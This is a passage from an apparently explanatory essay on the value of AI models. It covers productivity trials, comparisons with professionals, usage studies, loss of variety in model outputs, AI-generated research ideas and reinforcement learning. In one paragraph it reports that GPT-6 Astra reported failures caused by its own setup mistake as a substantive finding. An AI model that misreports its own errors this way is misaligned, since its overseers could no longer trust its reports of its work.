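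The best-known negative result comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers to complete 246 tasks on large projects they had worked on for years, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected to be 24% faster with it, and afterwards they still believed they had been 20% faster. Coding tools have improved enormously since early 2025, so the 19% slowdown is weak evidence about programmers today. But the programmers' mistaken estimates are still a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

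An earlier experiment, cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, found that programmers with an AI tool wrote a simple web server twice as fast as those without it. This is compatible with the METR result, because a web server is a standard exercise that probably appeared many times in the model's training data, whereas the METR programmers had far more knowledge of their own projects than the model did.

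Pairing a person with a competent model also doesn't guarantee a better result than either would get alone. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 100 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two would have done alone. People sometimes reject good advice and accept bad advice, and checking advice takes time.

### Comparisons with paid professionals

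Workplace trials measure what a person can do with AI. Two large tests from 2025 instead gave models whole pieces of paid work and compared the results with what professionals had produced.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 mostly digital occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task took an expert seven hours on average and consisted of a request, often with reference files, for something like a spreadsheet or a slide deck. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which.

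The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. The newsletter post *Real AI Agents and Real Work* predicted that the next generation would beat the experts on average if the trend held, and OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. These percentages are inexact because two human graders agreed only 71% of the time, and some could probably recognise a model by its style (Grok occasionally referred to itself by name). Much of what held the first models back was mundane. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting, and a prompt telling it to check its work carefully raised its win rate by 5 percentage points.

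The second test produced a very different result. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought finished projects from freelancers, including animations, architectural designs and data analyses, along with the original instructions and files. The final 240 projects had taken the freelancers a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5. Trained evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept each AI system's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best system passed on 2.5% of projects. The Daily Beast reported that the systems did poor-quality work on about half of the projects and failed to complete about a third.

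Both tests measured whether the AI had matched a professional, so the gap between 47.6% and 2.5% must come mainly from differences in the work. The freelance projects were about four times as long on average, and many involved video, 3D models or other visual work that language models were bad at. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that GDPval covers tasks many professions share, such as writing and web research, that models were already good at. The 2.5% came from 2025 systems and doesn't measure current ones.

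A model can lose most of its comparisons with professionals and still be well worth using. Suppose an expert needs seven hours for a task and one hour to check a model's attempt, and redoes the task from scratch if the attempt is bad. If 47.6% of attempts are good enough, the expert avoids an average of 3.3 hours of work per task and spends one hour checking, for a net saving of 2.3 hours. Using the model saves time on average whenever more than one attempt in seven is good enough.

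The same calculation for the freelance projects gives 2.5% of 28.9 hours, or about 43 minutes saved per project. A client who needed an hour to check the work would lose time. This estimate assumes that the successes were of average length and the failures worthless, neither of which is quite true. In both cases the value depends on how often the model reaches an ordinary professional standard and how quickly someone can tell whether it has, not on whether the model produces anything new.

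### Why a finished task is not a finished job

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval leaves out parts of real work. Each request contained everything needed to carry it out, whereas people at work often have to find out what the task is before they can start. The models did worse when the researchers removed some of the context. The tasks also excluded talking to other people, using a company's own software, and drawing on knowledge that experienced staff have never written down. The Remote Labor Index used longer projects but also excluded any that required dealing with the client.

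Errors also accumulate when one task depends on another. Someone with a 90% chance of success at each of ten steps completes all ten only about 35% of the time, unless they notice and fix their mistakes. People often notice because a colleague complains or the numbers look odd. A test that ends when the model submits its file doesn't measure this ability.

Some researchers have therefore tried models on their own jobs. In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Anson Ho of the research organisation Epoch AI called the usual reliance on benchmarks "searching under the streetlight", after the man who looks for his keys where the light is good. Ho gave AI several of his own tasks in February 2026, and it failed them all. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) described a larger attempt in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They gave six models 11 tasks from Epoch's daily work and graded the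 results by the standards Epoch sets for its employees. The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A person who handed in any of these results would have had to revise it or start again, so the score doesn't mean that the models could do 65% of the work. GPT-6 Astra made one mistake that would be hard for a busy manager to catch. It was running a small experiment on other models and allowed them too little text for their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about what those models could do.

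Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six she tested met the standard for employees, even though two of them lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, which combines many benchmarks. Epoch is a small organisation of AI researchers, so its tasks aren't typical of office work. But it has an advantage over most testers because the people who set the standard are the ones who would have to use the work.

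A model can suddenly become much more useful when it reaches the level of a competent employee. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its October test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A model saves an expert some time even if the expert has to check and repair its charts, but the expert can hand over the task once that is no longer necessary. Making a better chart than anyone at Epoch would have added very little.

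This also explains how a model can be near expert level while few jobs disappear. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026), who writes about AI at work, judged Anthropic's newest model "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He added that this leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

### What people use AI for

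Unlike tests of professional work, records of everyday use show what people choose to do with AI. In OpenAI's study *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to sort a large sample of messages by topic. Nearly 80% of conversations concerned practical guidance, looking up information or writing. Writing made up about 24% of messages and programming 4.2%. In about two-thirds of the writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise change text they had supplied, rather than write from scratch.

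By contrast, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) found in a report for Anthropic's Economic Index that computer and mathematical work, mostly coding, accounted for 36% of Claude conversations. The difference probably reflects who uses each product more than what each model can do. Both studies date from 2025, before AI agents could work for many hours on their own, so the shares may well have changed.

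Most of this use seems to require only what a well-informed friend or a decent editor could provide. But the categories don't measure how much of the output is new. "Coding" covers both a routine login form and an algorithm that nobody had thought of, and a mathematician testing a new proof might be counted as seeking information. A classifier can label a message from its topic alone, but judging whether the answer was new would require comparing it with everything people had already written on the subject.

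Counting messages also gives them all equal weight. If one conversation in a million led to a new drug, it would barely change these figures, but it might be worth more than all the others combined. Usage studies are therefore good evidence that people find ordinary answers useful, but they can't show how much of AI's total value comes from those answers.

Other evidence suggests that people use much AI output with little change. In an Epoch AI survey, workers kept about two-thirds of AI outputs with at most minor edits, made larger changes to 27% and mostly redid 5%. Light editing could mean that the work was good or that nobody checked it closely. Epoch found no consistent relationship between how much people edited and how much time they said they had saved.

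### When the product is a copy of human behaviour

For some purposes, a model that did better than people would be faulty. A government department testing a tax letter wants to know how taxpayers will misread it. A political scientist testing a survey question wants the answers voters would give, including the confused ones.

Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, tried to build such copies of individuals. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The researchers gave a language model each person's transcript and asked it to answer a long social survey as that person would. Because people don't always give the same answers twice, the participants took the survey two times, two weeks apart, and the researchers divided the model's accuracy by each person's own consistency. If you repeat 80% of your earlier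 answers and the model matches 68% of your earlier answers, it scores 85%. The average score on the survey was roughly 85%, compared with around 70% for models given only a person's age, sex, race and political views.

A score of 85% is impressive, but it doesn't mean that the model gets 85% of answers right. The method also saves less work than it might seem to, because someone still has to find a thousand people and interview each of them for two hours. The copies are most useful for predicting how those same people would answer further questions, and their accuracy could be much lower on a subject that the interview never touched. They also predicted survey answers better than behaviour in economic games, where people decide how to share real money.

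*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., *Nature*, 2025) introduced Centaur, a more general model of human choices. Binz and colleagues fine-tuned an open language model to predict each choice in text versions of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people had made over 10 million choices. In nearly all the experiments, Centaur outperformed psychologists' specialised models at predicting the choices of people whose data weren't used in training. It also predicted choices well in some experiments that differed from those in its training data.

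The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues objected that a model can predict people's choices without working the way people do. When they tested Centaur's short-term memory, it could recall as many as 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven. This is an error in a model of the human mind, though such a memory would be an advantage in almost any other product. The error is worrying because a researcher might rely on Centaur in a new experiment without knowing which human limits it lacks.

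The methods that help a model outperform its sources can also make it worse at simulating people. Lowering the temperature made the chess models stronger because it removed individual players' blunders. If 60% of voters support a policy and 40% oppose it, a model that samples from those probabilities will give a realistic poll, but at a temperature near zero every simulated voter will support the policy. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee et al., 2024) found a milder form of this problem in ChatGPT. Its average ratings of political and social groups were often close to those in a real American survey, but its answers varied too little. They also changed with the wording of the prompt and the month in which the researchers asked.

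### Why ordinary quality can be worth a lot

Unlike buyers of simulated respondents, most buyers would be happy with better answers at the same price. But better answers usually cost more, and often the buyer doesn't need them. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) notes that many tasks already can't justify the price of Claude Fable 5.2. Once a customer email is polite and correct, a more brilliant one is worth little more, so the sensible choice is the cheapest model that gets it right. The price of that model is also falling, and *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) describes the decline as faster than for any other transformative technology.

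When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, it recommended even this model for filling out online forms, updating customer records and organising a calendar. The company also reports that on a test of such computer work, the model took about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for an earlier model, and got more tasks right. A careful person might be just as fast, but giving the task to an agent frees that person to do something else until it's time to check the result.

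Availability matters because the alternative to an ordinary answer is often no answer. A tenant who has a question about a lease at eleven at night and would pay at most $20 for an answer won't ask a lawyer who charges $300. A competent answer from a chatbot for a few cents therefore creates up to $20 of value without taking any work from a lawyer. The risk is that the tenant can't tell a competent answer from a bad one. The software company's agents knew their product well enough to ignore a poor suggestion, but a tenant who needs to ask about a lease doesn't know enough to do the same.

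A model can be competent in more fields than any single professional. In GDPval, the same model attempted the work of 44 occupations, and Procter & Gamble's research staff used AI to supply commercial knowledge they lacked. The owner of a small shop needs some bookkeeping, some marketing and sometimes some employment law, but rarely enough of any one to hire somebody. The owner could use a model every day if it were merely competent at all three, even though an accountant would learn nothing new about accounting from it.

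## What is lost when a model gives the typical human answer?

A competent slogan is enough for a small shop unless the other shops on the street ask the same model and get nearly the same one. Each slogan is fine on its own, so a test that grades one answer at a time will miss the problem.

### How a model loses variety

Learning to predict text needn't reduce variety, because a base model produces common answers only in proportion to how common they are. Lowering the temperature makes it produce them disproportionately often, and so does training on human ratings, because raters seem to like familiar text.

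In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether raters prefer typical answers. Psychologists have long found that people like things they have seen before and more readily believe statements that are easy to read. From a public dataset in which people had rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They measured how typical each answer was by the probability a base model gave its words. Raters tended to call the more typical answer more helpful. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when it was clearly the more typical of the pair than when it was clearly the less typical.

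Two correct answers can differ in quality, and the more typical one may be clearer. Some of what the researchers call bias could therefore be good judgment by the raters. Either way, training on these ratings will narrow a model's output.

Suppose a rater's score is the true quality of an answer plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model, so that α measures the rater's preference for typical text. Training usually penalises the model for moving away from the base model, with a strength β. The optimal model then raises each answer's original probability to the power 1 + α/β and multiplies the result by a factor that depends on quality. When several answers are equally good, the quality factor cancels out, and the remaining power has the same effect as lowering the temperature.

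Suppose a base model can produce five equally funny jokes about coffee, and tells one of them 40% of the time and the other four 15% each. If α equals β, the power is 2, and the trained model tells the most common joke 64% of the time and each of the others 9%. If α is three times β, it tells the most common joke 93% of the time, so a mild preference among raters determines which joke nearly every user hears. This matters much less for a question with one right answer, because the quality factor mostly determines the model's answer.

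Raters' preferences can't fully explain the loss of variety, though. Zhang, Yu and colleagues also measured the variety of poems by Tulu, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. On a scale where 100% means the poems have nothing in common, the base model scored 45.4%. Fine-tuning on demonstrations cut this to 20.8%, so more than half the variety was lost before the model was trained on preferences, which lowered the score further to 10.8%.

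The demonstrations themselves can be repetitive. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's frequent use of lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Fine-tuning also does not always make a model's output less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models were more varied than the data they were meant to match, and that further fine-tuning could correct either too much or too little variety.

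### One good answer or ten different ones

Suppose each attempt at a proof has a 30% chance of working. Ten attempts using unrelated approaches have a 97% chance of at least one success, but ten copies of the same attempt have only a 30% chance. A test that scores the average attempt can't distinguish the two cases. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) makes the same point about mathematical proofs, and *PRISM* (2026) adds that narrowing a model's range of answers makes rare but better ones harder to find.

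An early experiment found a similar split in stories that people wrote with AI's help. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. About a third worked alone, a third could ask GPT-4 for one short idea for a story, and the rest could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had help.

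Writers who could get five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness, meaning how suitable and publishable the story was. The gains went mostly to the less creative writers, whom the researchers had identified by asking everyone to name ten words as different from one another as possible. The most creative writers gained almost nothing, much like the best support agents at the software company.

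However, the stories written with AI ideas were more similar to one another. The increase was modest, about a tenth of the range of similarity among the stories written without AI. Doshi and Hauser describe this as a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using the tool but readers get a narrower choice. GPT-4 supplied only a starting idea, so the experiment is a poor guide to what happens when a current model writes the whole story.

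### Do different models give different answers?

If each model had its own habits, people could get variety by switching between models. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this with 100 open-ended requests based on what real users had asked a chatbot. They collected 50 answers to each request from each model, and reported on 25 models in detail. They compared the answers using software that represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers, so that two texts with nearly the same meaning have a similarity close to 1.

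When one model answered the same request several times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Switching models added only a little variety, since the average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both used the words "Elevate your iPhone with our" in advertisements for phone cases. Two other models produced the same nine-word motto, but both belong to Alibaba's Qwen family and may well have shared training data.

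These numbers are less bad than they look, because Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is between 0.1 and 0.2. Any two sensible answers to the same request share a subject and a good deal of vocabulary. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, therefore measured the similarity between answers that expressed different ideas in reply to the same request, such as one that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief. The typical similarity of such pairs was about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some sameness remains even against this stricter baseline.

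Nobody yet knows whether people would do better. "Time is a river" is one of the oldest metaphors, and a crowd of human writers might overuse it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but they discarded the results because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

They also found that newer models were about as repetitive as older ones. Across 15 models, the average similarity between answers from the same model was 0.805, and 80.5% of the metaphors for time involved a river. (The matching digits are a coincidence.) Time was one of the least varied of their 12 topics. The newest models tested were Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so later ones may differ.

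### Asking for variety

The easiest remedy is to ask for more than one answer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee together with the probability of each. They reason that a narrowed model will give the most typical reply to any request, but the most typical reply to a request for a range of jokes is a varied set. In creative writing, this method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much measured variety as a plain request. The Tulu model's score for poems went from 10.8% back up to about 30%.

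Much of the benefit may come just from asking for a list. When people rated the variety of pairs of jokes from 1 to 4, jokes from plain requests scored 1.83, those from requests for five jokes scored 2.93, and those from requests for five jokes with probabilities scored 3.01. The probabilities helped more with poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no advantage in one comparison, which used simple questions with many valid answers. GPT-4o covered 93% of the valid answers within 100 answers when asked for all of them at once, and 78% with the original verbalized-sampling prompt.

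Schaeffer and colleagues tried rewording the request, for example by telling the model to be a poet known for startling imagery. The most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of different ideas (a count that gives rare ones less weight) rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. They didn't check whether the answers were still good. Prompting can clearly restore some variety, but there is little evidence that it produces many more ideas rather than more varied wording.

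### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

In the best-known test of AI-generated research ideas, expert reviewers rated them as more novel than ideas from human researchers. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked 49 researchers for one project idea each on new ways of prompting language models, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet produce ideas on the same topics. The team put every idea into the same writing style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing where they came from. On a ten-point scale, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84.

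The researchers probably did not submit their best ideas. Of the 49, 37 had thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it only in the top 43% of their past ideas. The AI ideas were the top picks from 4,000 that the model had generated on each topic. Only about 200 of each 4,000 were distinct, even though the model's instructions included the earlier titles and told it not to repeat them. The system could therefore seem more original than an expert to a reviewer who read one idea, but extremely repetitive to anyone who read them all.

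Picking the best of 4,000 ideas also requires a good judge. Si and colleagues found that reviewers agreed on which ideas were strong and which were weak 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best AI judge agreed with the reviewers 53% of the time.

Experts could barely agree about the ideas on paper, so the next step was to carry them out. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them an idea from either an expert or the AI. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on their projects and wrote short papers about them. Another group of 58 experts then reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

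| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas on paper | AI ideas carried out | Expert ideas on paper | Expert ideas carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas' scores fell much more than the experts' did, by too much to attribute to chance. The experts' ideas also finished slightly ahead, but with only 43 projects, that lead could easily be due to chance. The study is good evidence that the AI ideas' early advantage was an illusion, but weak evidence that they were worse than the experts' ideas.

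Reviewers often assumed that a proposed method would work, and said so in their comments. Once there were results, they could see that some methods hardly improved on simpler ones, and they noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. Ambition was part of the problem, since six of the AI proposals called for people to judge the outputs, which sounded impressive, but the researchers who carried them out used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Leaving out these six projects didn't change the result.

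The fall in the *novelty* score is odd, because the researchers weren't allowed to change the method they had been given. Perhaps a finished paper makes it easier to see how close a method is to earlier work, or perhaps reviewers give a higher novelty score to anything that excites them. Either way, a high novelty score for a proposal mostly means that the reader hasn't seen the idea before. It is easy to produce unfamiliar ideas by combining things that nobody has combined, often because there is no point in combining them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, so its scores don't indicate how good today's models are, but anyone who judges a current model by how original its proposals sound faces the same problem.

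### Copying the style of a stronger model

Surface qualities also misled people who judged small models trained on a stronger model's answers. In 2023, many developers hoped to match ChatGPT cheaply by training open models on its answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tried this with models of up to 13 billion parameters in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. About 70 crowd workers rated roughly 70% of the imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

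But on tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming, the imitators did no better than the same models without the extra training, and sometimes did worse. They had learned to write confident, well-organised answers like ChatGPT's, and the crowd workers often didn't know enough to spot the mistakes. In one example, an imitator's explanation of a machine-learning method had the same layout as ChatGPT's but was entirely wrong.

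Narrow imitation worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues trained a model on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to factual questions that Wikipedia can answer, and its accuracy on such questions rose quickly towards ChatGPT's. They argued that a small set of examples can teach one skill but can't replace the enormous amount of knowledge a stronger model picks up in pre-training.

In a later experiment consistent with this, Zhang, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 competition-style mathematics questions each, had a 32-billion-parameter model solve them, and trained three much smaller models on the solutions. The small models averaged 32.8% on three mathematics tests before this training. Training on questions that the larger models had written one at a time lowered the average to 30.6%, while training on questions from the best-performing version of verbalized sampling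 raised it to 37.5%. So a small model can gain real ability from a stronger model's worked solutions, at least within one subject, but repetitive examples can cancel the benefit. The 2023 result applies to imitating a little of everything, not to imitation in general.

### Where sameness costs money

Most users won't notice this loss because they need only one good answer. Jiang and colleagues sorted about 35,000 real requests and found that three-quarters had more than one good answer, but someone who asks for a birthday poem, for example, needs just one poem. Only about 15% of the open-ended requests involved brainstorming, where a user plausibly wants several different ideas at once.

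In a lot of paid work, sameness is an advantage. Two customers who ask an insurer the same question about their policy should get the same answer, and an accountant should add up invoices in the standard way. Buyers want the typical answer every time when it is also the right one, as it was for the chess players' votes.

Similar answers waste money when a buyer pays for many attempts and keeps only the best, as with proofs, drug candidates or headlines, because the extra attempts add little. They are also a problem when an idea loses value if others have it too. Suppose a new kind of snack could earn $1 million a year, and ten companies ask a model what to launch. If the model suggests that snack to all ten and they split the market evenly, each earns $100,000, even though a consultant grading the suggestion for any one company would have given it full marks.

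### Beliefs that contradict the data

Felin and Holweg (2024), writing about business strategy in *Theory Is All You Need*, argue that prediction from existing data cannot replace human judgment under uncertainty. In their view, a firm gains an advantage by acting on a belief that the available data contradicts, because if the data already supported the belief, rivals could read the same data and do the same thing. They call this mismatch a "data–belief asymmetry".

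Felin and Holweg use the example of heavier-than-air flight. By 1900, most attempts at powered flight had failed, and a system that made predictions from that record would have predicted that the next one would fail too. The Wright brothers had a theory about why the attempts were failing, which gave them specific things to test. When the published figures for lift didn't match how their gliders behaved, they built a small wind tunnel and measured the lift of many wing shapes. Felin and Holweg care most about this step, in which a causal theory leads people to intervene in the world and their experiments produce data that nobody had before.

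The example is a little too convenient, because its contrarian belief turned out to be true. Many equally confident inventors built machines that never left the ground. The data also included evidence in favor of flight, since birds fly and several people had already flown gliders. A good predictor might have correctly predicted that powered flight was possible and that any particular inventor would probably fail.

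Even if Felin and Holweg are right about where a firm's advantage comes from, most of what firms buy has nothing to do with that advantage. The Wright brothers paid for their experiments by selling and repairing bicycles, which didn't require them to hold an unpopular view. A company today may be built on one unpopular bet, but it still has to send invoices and answer customers every day. If it and its competitors all buy the same AI for that work, none of them gains an advantage over the others, but each will keep paying because doing the work by hand would cost more.

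Felin and Holweg also direct their argument at prediction from *existing* data. In the research-idea studies, the model readily proposed ideas that experts found unusual, but it had no way to find out which ones worked. Testing them took 43 people about 100 hours each. An AI system that can run the experiments and learn from the results is not limited to existing data, so their objection is much weaker against it.

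## Does learning by trial and error add abilities that human data lacked?

In October 2017 the AI laboratory DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that learned entirely by trial and error. It started from the rules and random moves, and was given no games between people to learn from. After three days of training it beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol the year before, 100 games to 0. After 40 days it was stronger than every earlier version.

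The two programs differed in design as well as in training data, so that match is not a clean test of how much human games help. For a better test, DeepMind's researchers also trained a network on expert games. It predicted experts' moves more accurately than the self-taught network did, but it played worse. According to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), the self-taught player was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. A player who is better than the experts must sometimes reject the move an expert would choose, so past a certain point, predicting experts' moves and winning games are different skills.

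### How self-play works

AlphaGo Zero's network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program uses both to search ahead through promising moves and likely replies to find which moves lead to strong positions. The search usually finds a better move than the network would choose alone. The program plays both sides of a game and records who won. Training then adjusts the network to give more probability to the moves that came out best in the search and to predict the winner more accurately. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats over millions of games.

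Part of this training is imitation, since the network learns to predict a player's moves. But that player is the same network given more computing time for each move, so it is always a little stronger than the network alone, and it improves every round. The ceiling proved for pure imitation doesn't apply here because it assumes a fixed group of experts.

Go suits this method unusually well. The rules are exact, so a computer can simulate the game perfectly. Each game has a clear result and takes little computing time. Self-play also keeps the difficulty right automatically, because an opponent of equal strength wins about half the games, so the program always has both successes and failures to learn from. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess), but both share all these advantages.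 Most work doesn't share them. In the study in which people carried out research ideas from AI and experts, for example, each attempt took a person about 103 hours, so a thousand attempts would take one person about 50 working years.

### The case for learning from experience

David Silver led the AlphaGo research, and Richard Sutton wrote much of the theory behind it. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that imitating people is enough to reproduce many human abilities "to a competent level", but probably not enough to achieve superhuman intelligence in many important fields. They give three reasons. The supply of human text good enough to improve a strong model is running out. Existing text doesn't contain theorems and technologies that people haven't discovered yet. And a model that learns from human ratings can't discover a strategy that the raters fail to appreciate.

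The second reason is weaker than it looks, because a theorem can be missing from the data even when everything needed to derive it is there. Gray's small transformer, for example, recovered a hidden output from its consequences. The third reason is stronger, and it applies to training on ratings as well as to imitation. In Silver and Sutton's example, an expert judging a cake recipe can only predict whether the cake will taste good, while the people who eat it can report whether it did. The difference can be large, as in the research-idea studies, where reviewers' high scores for the AI's proposals fell sharply once somebody had tried them.

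Silver and Sutton propose letting AI agents act in the world over months or years and learn from measured results, which they call grounded rewards. A fitness assistant might learn from its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps, and a language tutor from exam results. The user would state a goal in ordinary words, a second network would combine such measurements into a reward for that goal, and feedback on the user's satisfaction would be used to adjust the combination over time. Silver and Sutton also want agents to plan by predicting the effects of their actions, and to develop ways of reasoning that need not resemble human thought. They point out that a model trained only on the ideas of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and that people got past such ideas by testing them.

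Silver and Sutton's best recent example of learning by trial and error began with human data. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, first learned from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people. It then generated about 100 million more by trial and error, with a program checking each step. The human proofs were only about a thousandth of the total, but AlphaProof may still have needed them. Silver and Sutton also say that earlier reinforcement learning systems mastered games and simulators but not open-ended problems, and that human data then supplied the missing breadth. This is a good argument for combining human data with trial and error.

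In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton was more dismissive of imitation, saying that language models are about "mimicking people" and not about working out what to do. Patel made the same point as the Brahe argument, that predicting so much text must require a model of the world, and Sutton disagreed. But his criticism is aimed at models that only imitate. In a speech reported by The Decoder, he counted AlphaProof and the programming tool Claude Code among the systems capable of real discovery because they check what they produce, even though Claude Code runs on a language model that began by imitating people.

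Silver has founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to test the purest version of the idea. The investors Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe a planned "superlearner" that uses no pre-training or imitation. It is supposed to discover everything from motor skills to science through its own experience, in a world built to teach it. The British government's investment fund Sovereign AI (2026) has also invested. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'*, reported that the company raised $1.1 billion in April, at a valuation of $5 billion, and later hired several of Silver's former DeepMind colleagues. It appears not to have published any research results yet. Serious investors think the plan could work, which is some evidence for it, but nobody has shown that a system can learn language or physics the way AlphaGo Zero learned Go.

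### How a checker trains a language model

Most reinforcement learning in today's language models is less radical, starting from a model that already imitates people well and giving it problems with a verifiable reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists passed tests, valid proofs, satisfied constraints and simulator scores as examples of such rewards.

In a widely used method called GRPO, the model writes a group of attempts at the same problem, and training compares each attempt's score with the group's average. Suppose two of sixteen attempts are right and score 1, while the rest score 0, so the average is 0.125. Training makes the two right attempts more likely because they score far above the average, and the fourteen wrong ones less likely because they score slightly below it. If all sixteen are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing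 from them.

A problem can be too hard to learn from if the model almost never solves it. If the model has a 1% chance per attempt, a group of sixteen attempts contains at least one success about 15% of the time. At 0.01%, only about one group in 625 does. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that rewards are especially sparse when a model hasn't been exposed to a subject or a style of reasoning. A Go program avoids this problem because its opponent is never much stronger than it is. A fixed set of maths problems doesn't adjust to the learner, but in 2025 two research projects, Absolute Zero and R-Zero, had a model write new problems to suit the learner's current ability.

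The gains can still be large. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, after pre-training with no demonstrations in between. Its accuracy rose from 71.1% to 84.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 harder problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

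Researchers accept that gains like these are real, but disagree about whether the model learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before or only became more reliable at solving problems it could already solve sometimes.

### Does the base model catch up with more attempts?

Researchers try to tell the two apart with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with only a 1% chance of success per attempt therefore has about a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts.

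Yue, Chen and colleagues, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), used mathematics, programming and image problems to compare base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but as the number of attempts grew into the tens and hundreds, the base models caught up and often overtook them. On one set of university-level science and maths problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The paper was a runner-up for the best-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

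A hypothetical example shows how training can make a model both better and worse at solving problems. Out of 100 problems, a base model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of 80 and no chance of solving the other 20. On average, it solves 4% of the problems with one attempt at each, and practically all of the 80 with 256 attempts. After training, it has a 60% chance per attempt on each of 50 problems and no chance on the rest, so it solves 30% on average with one attempt but never more than 50 problems, however often it tries. Training has made its usual methods much more reliable but eliminated some rare ones that also worked.

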